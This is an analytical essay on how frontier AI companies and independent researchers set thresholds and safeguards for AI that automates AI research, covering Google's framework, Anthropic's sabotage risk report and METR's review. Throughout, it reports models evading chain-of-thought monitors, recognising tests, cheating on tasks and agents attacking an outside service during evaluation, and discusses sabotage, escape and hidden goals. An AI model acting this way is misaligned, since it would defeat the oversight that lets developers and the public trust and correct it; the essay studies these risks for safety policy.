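Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to catch a model that has not reached the level but whose successor might reach it before the next full assessment. Google may base the alert on test results, expert opinion or other information.

The gap needed between the alert and the critical level depends on the pace of progress. If Google assesses its models every six months, the alert needs to sit at least six months of progress below the critical level. If AI then doubles the pace, a model could cross that gap in three months, between assessments. Google says only that it "may" test more often or move the alert when this happens. For most dangers this is an occasional, minor problem. For the acceleration level it is more serious, because Google is watching for AI that speeds up progress, and that same speedup could make the warning come too late.

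When a model sets off an alert, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually to apply safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when models can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, as happened with Anthropic's task suites. The changes would be easier to trust if Google announced and explained each one.

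### Safety cases and the exemption for development

Once a model reaches a research level, Google requires a safety case before releasing it outside the company and before any "high-risk internal deployment". The second requirement matters because a model can do AI research for its developer without being released to customers. An internal governance body reviews the safety case and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

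Version 3.0 had applied this rule to "large scale" internal use. The new wording covers uses that could enable severe harm, and Google's examples are building internal security systems and automating AI research. This is an improvement, because ten engineers who let a model rewrite the code that trains its successor create more risk than ten thousand employees who use it to summarise meetings.

Google does not require a safety case for "further development", so it could find that a model has reached the automation level and keep training it, provided it considers the security adequate. The exemption makes some sense for a model that only receives training, which can do less damage than one with access to the company's code. But in modern reinforcement learning, models run programs and use tools during training, sometimes for hours at a time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an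 internal evaluation, which many people wouldn't call a deployment. Google defines internal deployment as a release to employees for internal use, which doesn't clearly cover this kind of training or evaluation.

The timing of Google's assessments leaves another gap. Google commits to a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and carries out other checks during development "as appropriate". Employees could use the model for research before the full assessment, and the rule about high-risk use takes effect only once Google has found that the model has reached a level. A model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up research, so Google can't make that finding before the use begins. The safety case would then cover only continued use, and the alert threshold would have to provide all the protection before that.

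Google could close most of this gap by requiring a short safety case before any model that has set off a research alert trains with tools or works on the company's own AI code. That would be much less disruptive than halting development, and Google already monitors its agents' actions.

### The lower level for stealth

Version 3.1 also has "tracked capability levels", for dangers that are significant but not severe. The one relevant to AI research covers stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about the setting in which the model is running. A model reaches this level if it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

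Google then assesses the danger periodically, including from high-risk internal use. It considers what the model can do, whether it tends to misbehave and how good the defences are. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). Google can also accept the risk without adding safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies needed to cause the harm.

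This is a better early warning for misalignment than either research level. A model can sabotage a research team without being able to replace it, and the danger it poses may depend more on whether it can evade its monitors than on how good it is at research. OpenAI ties its equivalent protections to hacking ability, which only partly overlaps with the ability to evade oversight.

Version 3.0 had an exploratory second level for models that could undermine control even while Google monitored their reasoning, but the only safeguard it offered was further research. Version 3.1 has no such level. Google may have thought it premature to keep a threshold without a response, but its absence is the framework's weak point, because a developer most needs a threshold when its main safeguard, monitoring, stops working.

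### The findings on Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed AI research among four main risk domains. Eleven months later, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) added an assessment of how far AI had automated its research as a whole. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

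thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the executive summary, which lists the levels that Google could not rule out Argon's approaching without safeguards. The list contains the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. It contains neither research level.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main figures behind the finding on research and Google's rating of the risk as "low for now".

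| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff survey | 12 senior managers and specialists took part |
| Production code written by AI | More than 75% |
| Code changes delegated entirely to an agent | 7.5% in April, 11.9% in September |
| Internal test of Argon | About half of the tasks solved |
| Rise in an index of 92 tests | 0.118 points a month since 1 April, against 0.091 before |

The gap between 75% and 11.9% illustrates why the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to automation. AI writes most of the code, but people still had to direct or correct about 88% of the changes. People also review every change before release, choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why training runs go wrong.

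But the delegated share grew by a factor of almost 1.6 in five months. If it kept growing by that factor every five months, more than half of the changes would be fully delegated by early 2028. Growth will probably be less regular than that, since agents presumably took the easiest changes first.

The index is most relevant to the acceleration level. Since April, Gemini's scores have risen about 30% faster than before, well short of the doubling that Google once used as an example. Google reports that the difference is not statistically significant, but that alone is weak reassurance, because with only a few models since April, the data might be consistent with anything from no change to nearly a doubling. Argon scored above the trend. Google attributes this to more investment and computing power, but outsiders can't test that explanation without knowing how much of each went into the model.

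A survey of 12 senior people is also weak evidence. METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16, and senior managers may be further from the daily work than the engineers Anthropic asked. The measurements of code and test scores strengthen Google's case. The finding that Argon can't replace a research team seems well supported, since the model failed half of an internal test and people made most of the important decisions. The finding on acceleration is plausible but much less certain.

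Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic in public. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to enter recursive self-improvement because Gemini models were helping to create the next Gemini. In a November interview with the Financial Times that Xataka describes, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu credited advances in recursive self-improvement with part of the jump in quality and the faster pace of releases. He also said that many of the gains came from investments made six or seven months earlier, and that there had been no sudden change.

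These remarks can be consistent with the safety report, because AI can help build its successor without making the whole process much faster. In 2025, for example, Google's AlphaEvolve agent sped up an important piece of Gemini's architecture by 23%. If that piece took up 5% of training time, the gain would shorten training by only about 1%. Frequent releases aren't proof of acceleration either. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw only a small gain from Carbon to Neon, the newest of them, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

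Still, a company shouldn't tell investors and customers that self-improvement is driving its progress while assuring regulators that it has no significant effect, unless it explains how both can be true. Google could explain this by publishing an estimate of how much slower its progress would be without AI. The October finding will also soon be out of date. Neon replaced Argon within weeks, and specialists at the three leading companies told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement was three to twelve months away.

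Argon's result on stealth is more worrying. As thezvi reads the report, the model is much more aware than its predecessors of when it is being tested. It can also often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. He quotes Argon's reasoning that it must not hijack a compiler because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. If a model behaves well because it expects researchers to be watching, its good behavior is little evidence of what it would do unobserved.

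Google rightly avoids training Argon directly against its monitors, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning instead of improving its behaviour. But the monitoring now depends partly on the penalty on hard tasks, which may shrink as models improve. The second stealth level that Google removed in April would have described that situation.

Google reached its verdict by weighing many kinds of evidence together, without a fixed score that would have decided it. thezvi notes that all the leading companies increasingly work this way. He thinks this approach can succeed in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only pretends to have one. So far he has found the three main developers' practical decisions reasonable.

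### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

METR's comparison of twelve company policies uses version 3.0 of Google's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's, so it predates the higher threshold Anthropic adopted in 2026. Among companies other than the three leading developers, the policies it covers vary widely in how they treat AI research.

Amazon has the most explicit threshold of the four companies here. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, sets a critical level for AI that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models. The definition puts no limit on how much this automation may cost. Because it requires AI to replace researchers, Amazon could speed up its research enormously without reaching the threshold.

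Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, has no separate category for AI research. It includes AI research under advanced autonomy, as an example of expert-level work that a model might complete alone. OpenAI used a similar arrangement in 2023. This approach is a reasonable way to look for general ability, but it does not specifically address a feedback loop.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI research. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. AI research is easy to miss this way because it causes harm through other abilities. Google addresses this by treating AI research as a risk factor for misuse, misalignment and wider disruption.

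xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorts risks into malicious use and loss of control. Its example of lost control is an AI that steals its own weights, for which it would need to manipulate people and hack computers. A model that obediently makes xAI's research much faster fits neither category, although it could leave the company with far less time to prepare for both.

All four texts date from 2025, and any of these companies may have added a research level since; Google revised its own framework twice between September 2025 and April 2026. The omissions matter because the leading developers may not be the only ones able to start a feedback loop. A developer slightly behind them has a strong incentive to use automated research to catch up, and without a threshold it has made no promise about what it will do when that begins to work.

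## Thresholds proposed by independent researchers

The companies that write AI research thresholds also have to meet the requirements that crossing them triggers. In spring 2025, researchers outside the large developers published two designs. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast automated research could speed up AI, wrote a note for the research organisation Forethought in March, and an expert workshop produced *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* in April. Davidson's safeguards depend mainly on the speed of AI progress, and he wants developers that lack them to pause. The workshop's safeguards start once AI does much of the research, even if progress is no faster than before.

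### The workshop's minimum safeguards

In 2024, an international group of scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not define approval. If an engineer accepts a thousand changes without reading them, her approval is only nominal. Workshop participants tried to describe what a developer would need beyond nominal approval.

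The lower threshold covers AI agents that significantly automate or accelerate AI development. The higher threshold applies once AI is likely to improve rapidly and autonomously to the point of having catastrophic abilities.

| Threshold | Danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Agents sabotage the work | Staff thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models |
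| Lower | Agents use the company's chips for their own ends | Tools that detect serious misuse, such as an unauthorised training run |
| Higher | Abilities improve before the government knows about them | Rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks to the developer's home government |
| Higher | Someone steals the software and repeats the improvement elsewhere | Security that stops outsiders, employees and AI systems from taking it |

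Sabotage belongs at the lower threshold because it requires access rather than speed. An agent that writes much of a company's code could plant malware in the development systems and build harmful abilities on the company's servers. A misaligned model might do this unprompted, or a rogue employee might direct an agent to do it. The damage could be hard to notice and expensive to undo, since a flaw in the training process can pass into every model the company trains with it.

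The higher threshold is harder to apply because a developer has to forecast rapid improvement. A developer that starts strengthening its security only once it forecasts such improvement may not have enough time to finish. Davidson wants companies to measure their pace of improvement long before then.

### Testing whether people understand the work

The safeguard about understanding is the hardest of the four to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a test for it that resembles a thesis defence. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They must deeply understand its design, its behaviour and how they made it, and have good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a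 model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. Someone on the team must understand each important part, but no one person has to know everything.

If the team fails, it stops developing that piece of work, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything. These penalties are much smaller than a company-wide pause, so a company would find them easier to apply. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime that makes human understanding a condition of continuing development.

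There is some evidence that developers' understanding of code is declining. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. Bodkin and colleagues also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comments are an imperfect measure, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add. An audit is also limited, because a team could explain a change well and still have missed a flaw that an AI hid in it.

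### Davidson's threshold for speed

In the Forethought note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Davidson offers what he calls a rough proposal for companies' scaling policies. He worries that AI could enable very rapid progress just when developers should be most cautious, and that dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone can manage them. He also worries that even a developer whose AI was safe might gain illegitimate power if it alone controlled a workforce equal to millions of top experts.

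Davidson is particularly concerned about progress that needs no new chips. At present, a company often has to wait for the next generation of chips or for investors' money, which slows everyone down. Rivals can also estimate how many chips it has, and so rule out that it is racing far ahead. Fast software progress would remove both the delay and the reassurance, and each company might then rush for fear that another already had.

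Davidson's threshold is AI that could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 12 months in that period, it would halve every four months at the threshold, an eightfold efficiency gain in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable model. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to have this effect.

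Davidson's threshold is a tripling of the pace of software progress, while Anthropic's is a doubling of the overall pace, which includes progress in chips. The two coincide in Anthropic's example of a normal year, where tripling the pace of software progress doubles the overall pace. But Davidson wants developers to act earlier, when the pace of software progress has doubled.

### Two warning signs

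Forethought's first warning sign is that a developer makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. If AI is very likely the reason, a year's worth of progress in six months is enough. Forethought proposes that developers measure their progress every two months and, if they see the warning sign, pause temporarily to find the cause even if it is unclear.

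The long window prevents a few lucky months from triggering the threshold, but it also delays detection of a real acceleration. This delay would occur whether software progress rose steadily to three times its normal pace over two years or jumped to that pace overnight.

| Path to triple the normal pace | 18-month measure reaches the line | Six-month measure reaches the line |
|---|---|---|
| Steady climb over 24 months | Month 21, at 2.75 times the normal pace | Month 15, at 2.25 times |
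| Overnight jump | Month 9, at 3 times | Month 3, at 3 times |

In the steady climb, the longer measure gives three months' warning before the danger threshold and the shorter one gives nine. After an overnight jump, neither gives any warning. The developer would be much better off gathering evidence about causes early, so that it can rely on the shorter measure. Davidson recommends starting controlled trials and staff surveys at once, partly for this reason.

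METR estimated that progress in Anthropic's benchmark scores sped up 1.9-fold in October 2025. If the company's software progress sped up by the same factor, the 18 months to October 2026 would contain about 29 months of normal progress, well short of the required 36. The last six months would contain 11.4, just short of the required 12. However, METR's margin of error includes values on both sides of the six-month threshold, and its baseline starts in 2024, not 2020, so nobody could say with confidence whether that threshold had been met.

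Davidson knew that the first sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so he added a test of the model itself. A developer might choose ten research tasks and argue that an AI unable to do five of them alone could not greatly speed up progress. The tasks can be easy at first, and the developer must design harder ones when models come close to passing. At every stage, it must be very implausible that an AI could fail the test and still triple the pace of progress.

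### What a developer would need in order to continue

If either sign appears, the developer pauses unless it has the necessary protections. Forethought gives priority to three of them. First, security must hold against a well-resourced state and against the company's own best AI. Davidson wants this because the world might need to stop AI development for a while, which would be very difficult once a reckless state had stolen the weights. Second, the developer must be able to guarantee that misaligned AI is not "poisoning" the development process, by some combination of training its models well, restricting what they can do and monitoring them. Third, a responsible outside organisation must approve the most important decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. Other companies should be able to see this happening, so that they have less reason to race.

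Davidson also suggests a speed limit, under which the company would work out how fast it could advance while its safety procedures still kept up, and promise not to go faster. He is least sure about a rule that the company should use at least twice as much of its internal inference compute for solving alignment as for improving capabilities. Both rules have an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less careful rival, but the pause does not.

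He admits that the protections are a sketch, and the one about misalignment may be impossible to satisfy at present. A developer can't guarantee that a model is not sabotaging its work if nobody has a reliable way to tell. The pause might therefore last until researchers make a major advance, a much larger sacrifice than "pause unless" suggests.

### Automated engineering at an ordinary pace

At a hypothetical AI developer, AI writes 90% of the code and runs most experiments, while people still choose what to study and decide which results to believe. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every 12 months, the same rate as before the company used AI.

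This company has crossed the workshop's lower threshold, which requires automation but not acceleration. It must make sure its staff understand how it trains and tests its models, and it needs tools that would catch an agent starting its own training run. It doesn't yet have to brief its government or adopt the strongest security, unless it has reason to think rapid improvement is likely.

Davidson's first warning sign is absent, since the company has made 18 months of progress in 18 months. The result of his second depends on which ten tasks the company chose. If at least five are engineering tasks, such as repairing a failed training run or making a program faster, the AI passes. The company must then pause. If it doubts that the model could speed up progress much, it can give the model to a few employees and measure the effect on their productivity. The trial would probably find a modest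 effect. The company could then continue, but it would have to review the decision every month for six months and prepare a new test that could trigger another pause.

The AI fails if six of the tasks require judgement about which research is worth doing. The company then only has to keep measuring, although Forethought also asks developers to strengthen their defences against sabotage as AI takes on more of the work. Forethought's note doesn't specify what those earlier defences should be.

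The choice of a single task could decide whether the company pauses. A company that wanted to avoid a pause would choose hard tasks, but Davidson's condition would make that choice difficult to justify. The company would have to show that an AI able to do all its engineering could not triple the pace, and METR objected to Anthropic's staff survey on the grounds that such an AI might triple it.

The workshop's rule suits this developer better than Davidson's pause, because the developer's immediate problem is that agents have access to nearly everything, and slower development wouldn't fix that. The pause would still be useful because it would produce a controlled measurement, and companies have mostly used opinion surveys instead. Anthropic's and Google's research thresholds would require nothing of this company, because its AI has neither replaced the researchers nor sped up progress.

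### Dangers that don't depend on speed

In June 2026, Apollo Research published a threat map of ways people could lose control of AI through its use in AI research, drawing on published scenarios and the organisation's own expertise. The map assumes a capable, scheming AI but not faster progress, so it supports the workshop's decision to act on automation alone.

The map covers only actions that an AI carries out itself. It therefore excludes theft by a foreign state and Davidson's main concern, an obedient model that speeds up research beyond what anyone can manage. Because the map assumes misalignment, it can show a developer where to put defences but not how likely those defences are to be needed. Apollo Research doesn't assume that the AI acts perfectly or avoids detection, so monitoring could still work.

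Apollo Research's follow-up, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, concerns how much monitoring people still do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the work that companies delegate to AI into doing research, reviewing it and making decisions. They argue that handing all three to AI could cause a loss of control even without an intelligence explosion.

By their figures, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those a week, which is about one in every one to two million of all transcripts. This counts only the dedicated safety review, and engineers also look at some of what their agents produce. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them all at the usual rate would take about two years.

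A company may also detect a problem much faster than it responds. In an incident at OpenAI in September, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A company could have the detection tools the workshop recommends and still leave an agent plenty of time to act. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the whole delay, and planting flaws in AI work to see how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

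Pistillo and colleagues are less convincing about who makes decisions. Their summary treats the growing share of work that Claude "leads" as evidence that companies increasingly leave safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. But a person still supervises and approves that work, and Pistillo and colleagues report that people keep control of major go-ahead decisions. It is fairer to worry about how well people judge what they approve. In a trial the paper cites, people's AI agents were secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

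### Uptake and criticism

In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson had already recommended similar warning signs, along with outside oversight and stronger security. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research about a year later. The company now asks, much as he does, whether AI has plausibly doubled progress. It's hard to tell whether he influenced the wording, since others were making similar proposals.

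Companies have taken up the measurements more readily than the pause. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list 14 possible measures, several of which would help show whether the workshop's thresholds or Davidson's had been reached. They rate tracking the efficiency of training as moderately to highly feasible. Controlled comparisons of people with and without AI are harder, because participants' skills vary and results from different years may not be comparable. Testing whether a company's defences would catch an AI told to sabotage its research is harder still, because it needs a realistic copy of the company's systems. They suggest starting with a record of which actions AI may take without human approval. This would take few resources and would show whether a company had reached the workshop's lower threshold.

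Some researchers doubt that any precise threshold can work. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but one objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Davidson's ten tasks are open to this criticism because models could learn to do them without becoming much better at research. His measure of speed is more closely tied to the danger, but may reveal it too late to prevent it. The objection mostly does not apply to the workshop's lower threshold, which concerns access and oversight that a company can examine today.

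## The public case that misaligned power-seeking is contained

A developer can measure how fast its research is moving without learning much about whether it can trust the AI doing the work. Some thresholds therefore also require the developer to publish a strong argument that its systems won't seek power against its wishes, or would fail if they tried. Anthropic added a version of this requirement to its policy in October 2024. It published a long argument of this kind in February 2026 and dropped the requirement two weeks later.

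### Why AI research calls for a public argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that agents much more intelligent than people, if they had problematic objectives, would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans because it would help them achieve other ends. For example, an AI that cared only about scoring well on some task would score better if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. The argument applies mainly to AI that pursues its goals fairly consistently, because a model that misbehaves in one setting and behaves well in the next is much less likely to carry out a long plan.

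For AI that does AI research, the argument continues in four steps:

1. The AI shapes the models that come after it and produces much of the evidence about their safety.
2. The developer can then no longer reassure people by pointing out that its AI isn't capable of serious harm.
3. It has to argue that the AI has no dangerous goals, or that the AI couldn't act on them.
4. It has to argue this publicly, because people outside the company bear most of the risk.

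AI already produces some of the safety evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a check for whether any of the model's training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, the full training code and asked it to score every task from 0 (no concern) to 100. No task scored above 18, although the check failed to run on a small minority of them.

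Producing evidence gives a model an opportunity to mislead its developer, but the model would also need a motive. It would have to pursue the same goal across thousands of unrelated jobs and hide every sign of this from the people and programs checking its work. The opportunity is therefore a reason for a developer to examine its models' goals, but it isn't evidence that those goals are bad.

As models become more capable, the case that they are too limited to carry out serious sabotage weakens gradually. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they produce. It considers sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. A company that had replaced its research staff with AI would almost certainly be using models in this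 second way. A company that had doubled its pace of research might not be, because people could still be directing the AI and correcting its mistakes. Meeting the substitution condition therefore weakens the case more than meeting the acceleration condition, which is the one Anthropic said it had met in November 2026.

Once a developer can no longer rely on a model's limited ability for reassurance, it needs evidence about the model's goals or about safeguards. Nobody can yet read a model's goals directly, so evidence about them comes from its behaviour, its training and early attempts to interpret its internal workings. Safeguards are easier to test, because a developer can check whether its monitoring catches bad behaviour that testers have planted. But safeguards that hold against one model may not hold against a more capable one, so a developer would want both kinds of evidence.

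The requirement that the case be public is the easiest step to dispute. If outsiders bear the risk, someone outside the company should be able to check the argument, but not necessarily everyone. A nuclear plant's operator submits its safety case to a regulator, and the public relies on the regulator's judgement. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement for AI would probably be similar, with third parties deciding which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough. Until someone has that authority, publication is the main substitute. Since a detailed account of a company's monitoring could help an attacker, a developer could publish its reasoning and conclusions and show the rest to independent reviewers.

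### The affirmative case

Anthropic (2024) expected that, once a model crossed the AI research threshold, the company would require itself to make "a strong affirmative case" about the danger from misaligned models. Someone would have to be accountable both for the argument and for how the company put it into practice. In March 2025, Anthropic made the requirement firmer and attached it to AI R&D-4, the level at which AI could do an entry-level researcher's job.

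*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), an online comparison of company policies, quotes the 2025 wording, which had two parts. Anthropic had to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It did not have to cover every conceivable danger, and it had a lot of discretion over what counted as "acceptable". Still, it had to argue that it was safe to continue, rather than just report that nothing had gone wrong.

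Anthropic also used the phrase "affirmative case" for its argument that a model's capabilities were still below a threshold. That argument did not address what goals the model might have. As that argument became harder to make, the case about misaligned goals became more important.

Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as of summer 2025. The announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describes the exercise as preparation for obligations that might arise under the policy. Anthropic found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It commissioned an internal review and an external one. METR wrote the external one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and saw drafts with and without the redactions.

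*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the conclusion as unsurprising but the precedent as very important, because no developer had previously made anything like a safety case for a model. The pilot also showed that such a document takes a long time to produce. Anthropic put completeness ahead of speed, so at the end of October the report described the summer's models, and Anthropic released the more capable Opus 4.5 the following month.

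### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report meeting the standard that AI R&D-4 would require for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did so for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while maintaining that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. The model must be acting on its own, so the report excludes deliberate misuse by people. It includes honest mistakes, since a model could corrupt an important safety experiment without meaning to.

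Most of the report concerns "coherent" misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across many situations while trying to hide them. Anthropic concentrates on these because a model without them is unlikely to be systematically resisting its tests and safeguards. It concedes that it has a weaker case against misalignment that appears only in particular situations, because its tests may not have included those situations.

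The case depends on four claims. The table compares them with the verdicts in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR read a complete version of the risk report for this review.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals | Agreed | Sufficient |
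| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm despite monitoring and security | Agreed | Significant issues |

Anthropic bases its claim about training partly on experience with earlier Claude models. People had used them widely, sometimes for important work, and nobody had seen the warning signs that coherent misaligned goals would probably produce. Anthropic expected the same of Opus 4.6 because it was similar to Opus 4.5. The company warns that this reasoning won't work for every future model, because it requires long experience with a predecessor that was trained similarly and wasn't much weaker. A feedback loop would undermine the reasoning, since each model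 would spend less time in use and might differ more from the one before.

Anthropic also avoids training its models on extremely long tasks or tasks that involve acting in the real world, because these could reward a model for gaining influence. This restraint may be hard to keep up, since a company that wants AI to run research projects lasting months has an obvious reason to train it on tasks of that length.

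The most interesting evidence comes from attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. In one experiment, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily confessing. This suggests that a model is unlikely to end up with a well-hidden goal by accident. But most of these experiments used weaker models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.

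The claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals supports much of the rest of the case. If a model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals before testing, and the tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If the tests would expose it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 3.6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why METR could agree that Anthropic had found nothing and still be unsure how reassuring that was.

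Anthropic then considers eight ways in which sabotage could lead to disaster. A model might do poor work on safety research, either generally or on selected projects. It might leave weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains later models. It might escape and operate independently, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government. For each, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the danger and estimates how strong they are.

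It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". The phrase is hard to interpret without a number, because it could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Most people would see a great difference between those for a catastrophe on this scale. METR similarly complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no coherent dangerous goals.

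### METR's review

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It fully agreed that the risk was small for five of the eight routes to disaster and mostly agreed for the other three. But it had two major objections to the reasoning.

Opus 4.6 might have recognised some tests of its goals as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. METR knew of clearly misaligned actions, such as cheating on tasks, that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. None was severe, but an assessment that missed these might have missed others.

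METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. The lack of evidence matters because the model's limits are one reason to think the safeguards would hold.

METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence for a released model, but a developer can't have it on the day it first lets a model work on the developer's own research. The danger from automated research begins that day, so the earliest and perhaps most important version of the case that misaligned power-seeking is contained would have to be made without that evidence.

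The review also shows how much an outsider can learn by asking questions. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften its objections. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

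METR was largely satisfied with Anthropic's removal of five passages from the public version. It thought publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could safely have been included. Anthropic redacted METR's later study of Anthropic's research pace much more heavily, which suggests that developers find it easier to publish their reasons for trusting a model than evidence of how fast they are progressing.

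### From a requirement to a recommendation

Two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3. GovAI points out that the company no longer commits to making an affirmative case. Anthropic instead recommends that every frontier developer past the AI research threshold make a "strong argument", part of which concerns misalignment. The developer should argue that its models were not trained with dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, so it can again choose between evidence about goals and evidence about safeguards.

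Version 3 also has a separate trigger for misalignment, which a developer should reach earlier. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for independent action and deception. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic says a developer at this point should argue that its AI won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The first version of the argument can be fairly simple and depend mostly on what the AI can't do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer would add access restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's tendencies.

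Google has a separate level for stealth, so it also starts to examine misalignment before AI can replace a research team. A developer that starts writing its case this early has time to find what is missing. Anthropic's scheme now requires a developer to make a much better case at the AI research threshold than before it.

At the earlier trigger, Anthropic plans to do less than it recommends. In Risk Reports published every three to six months, it will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee that it will, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

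### Risk Reports

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models. It also covers any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic always treats models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research as meeting this condition. For each danger, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and, if so, whether it meets the standard it recommends to everyone. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks.

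Anthropic still has to examine whether it has a strong argument, but the answer can now be no. An affirmative case had to show that the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A Risk Report has to describe the risk, whatever its level, so Anthropic could publish one admitting that the danger was high and then continue.

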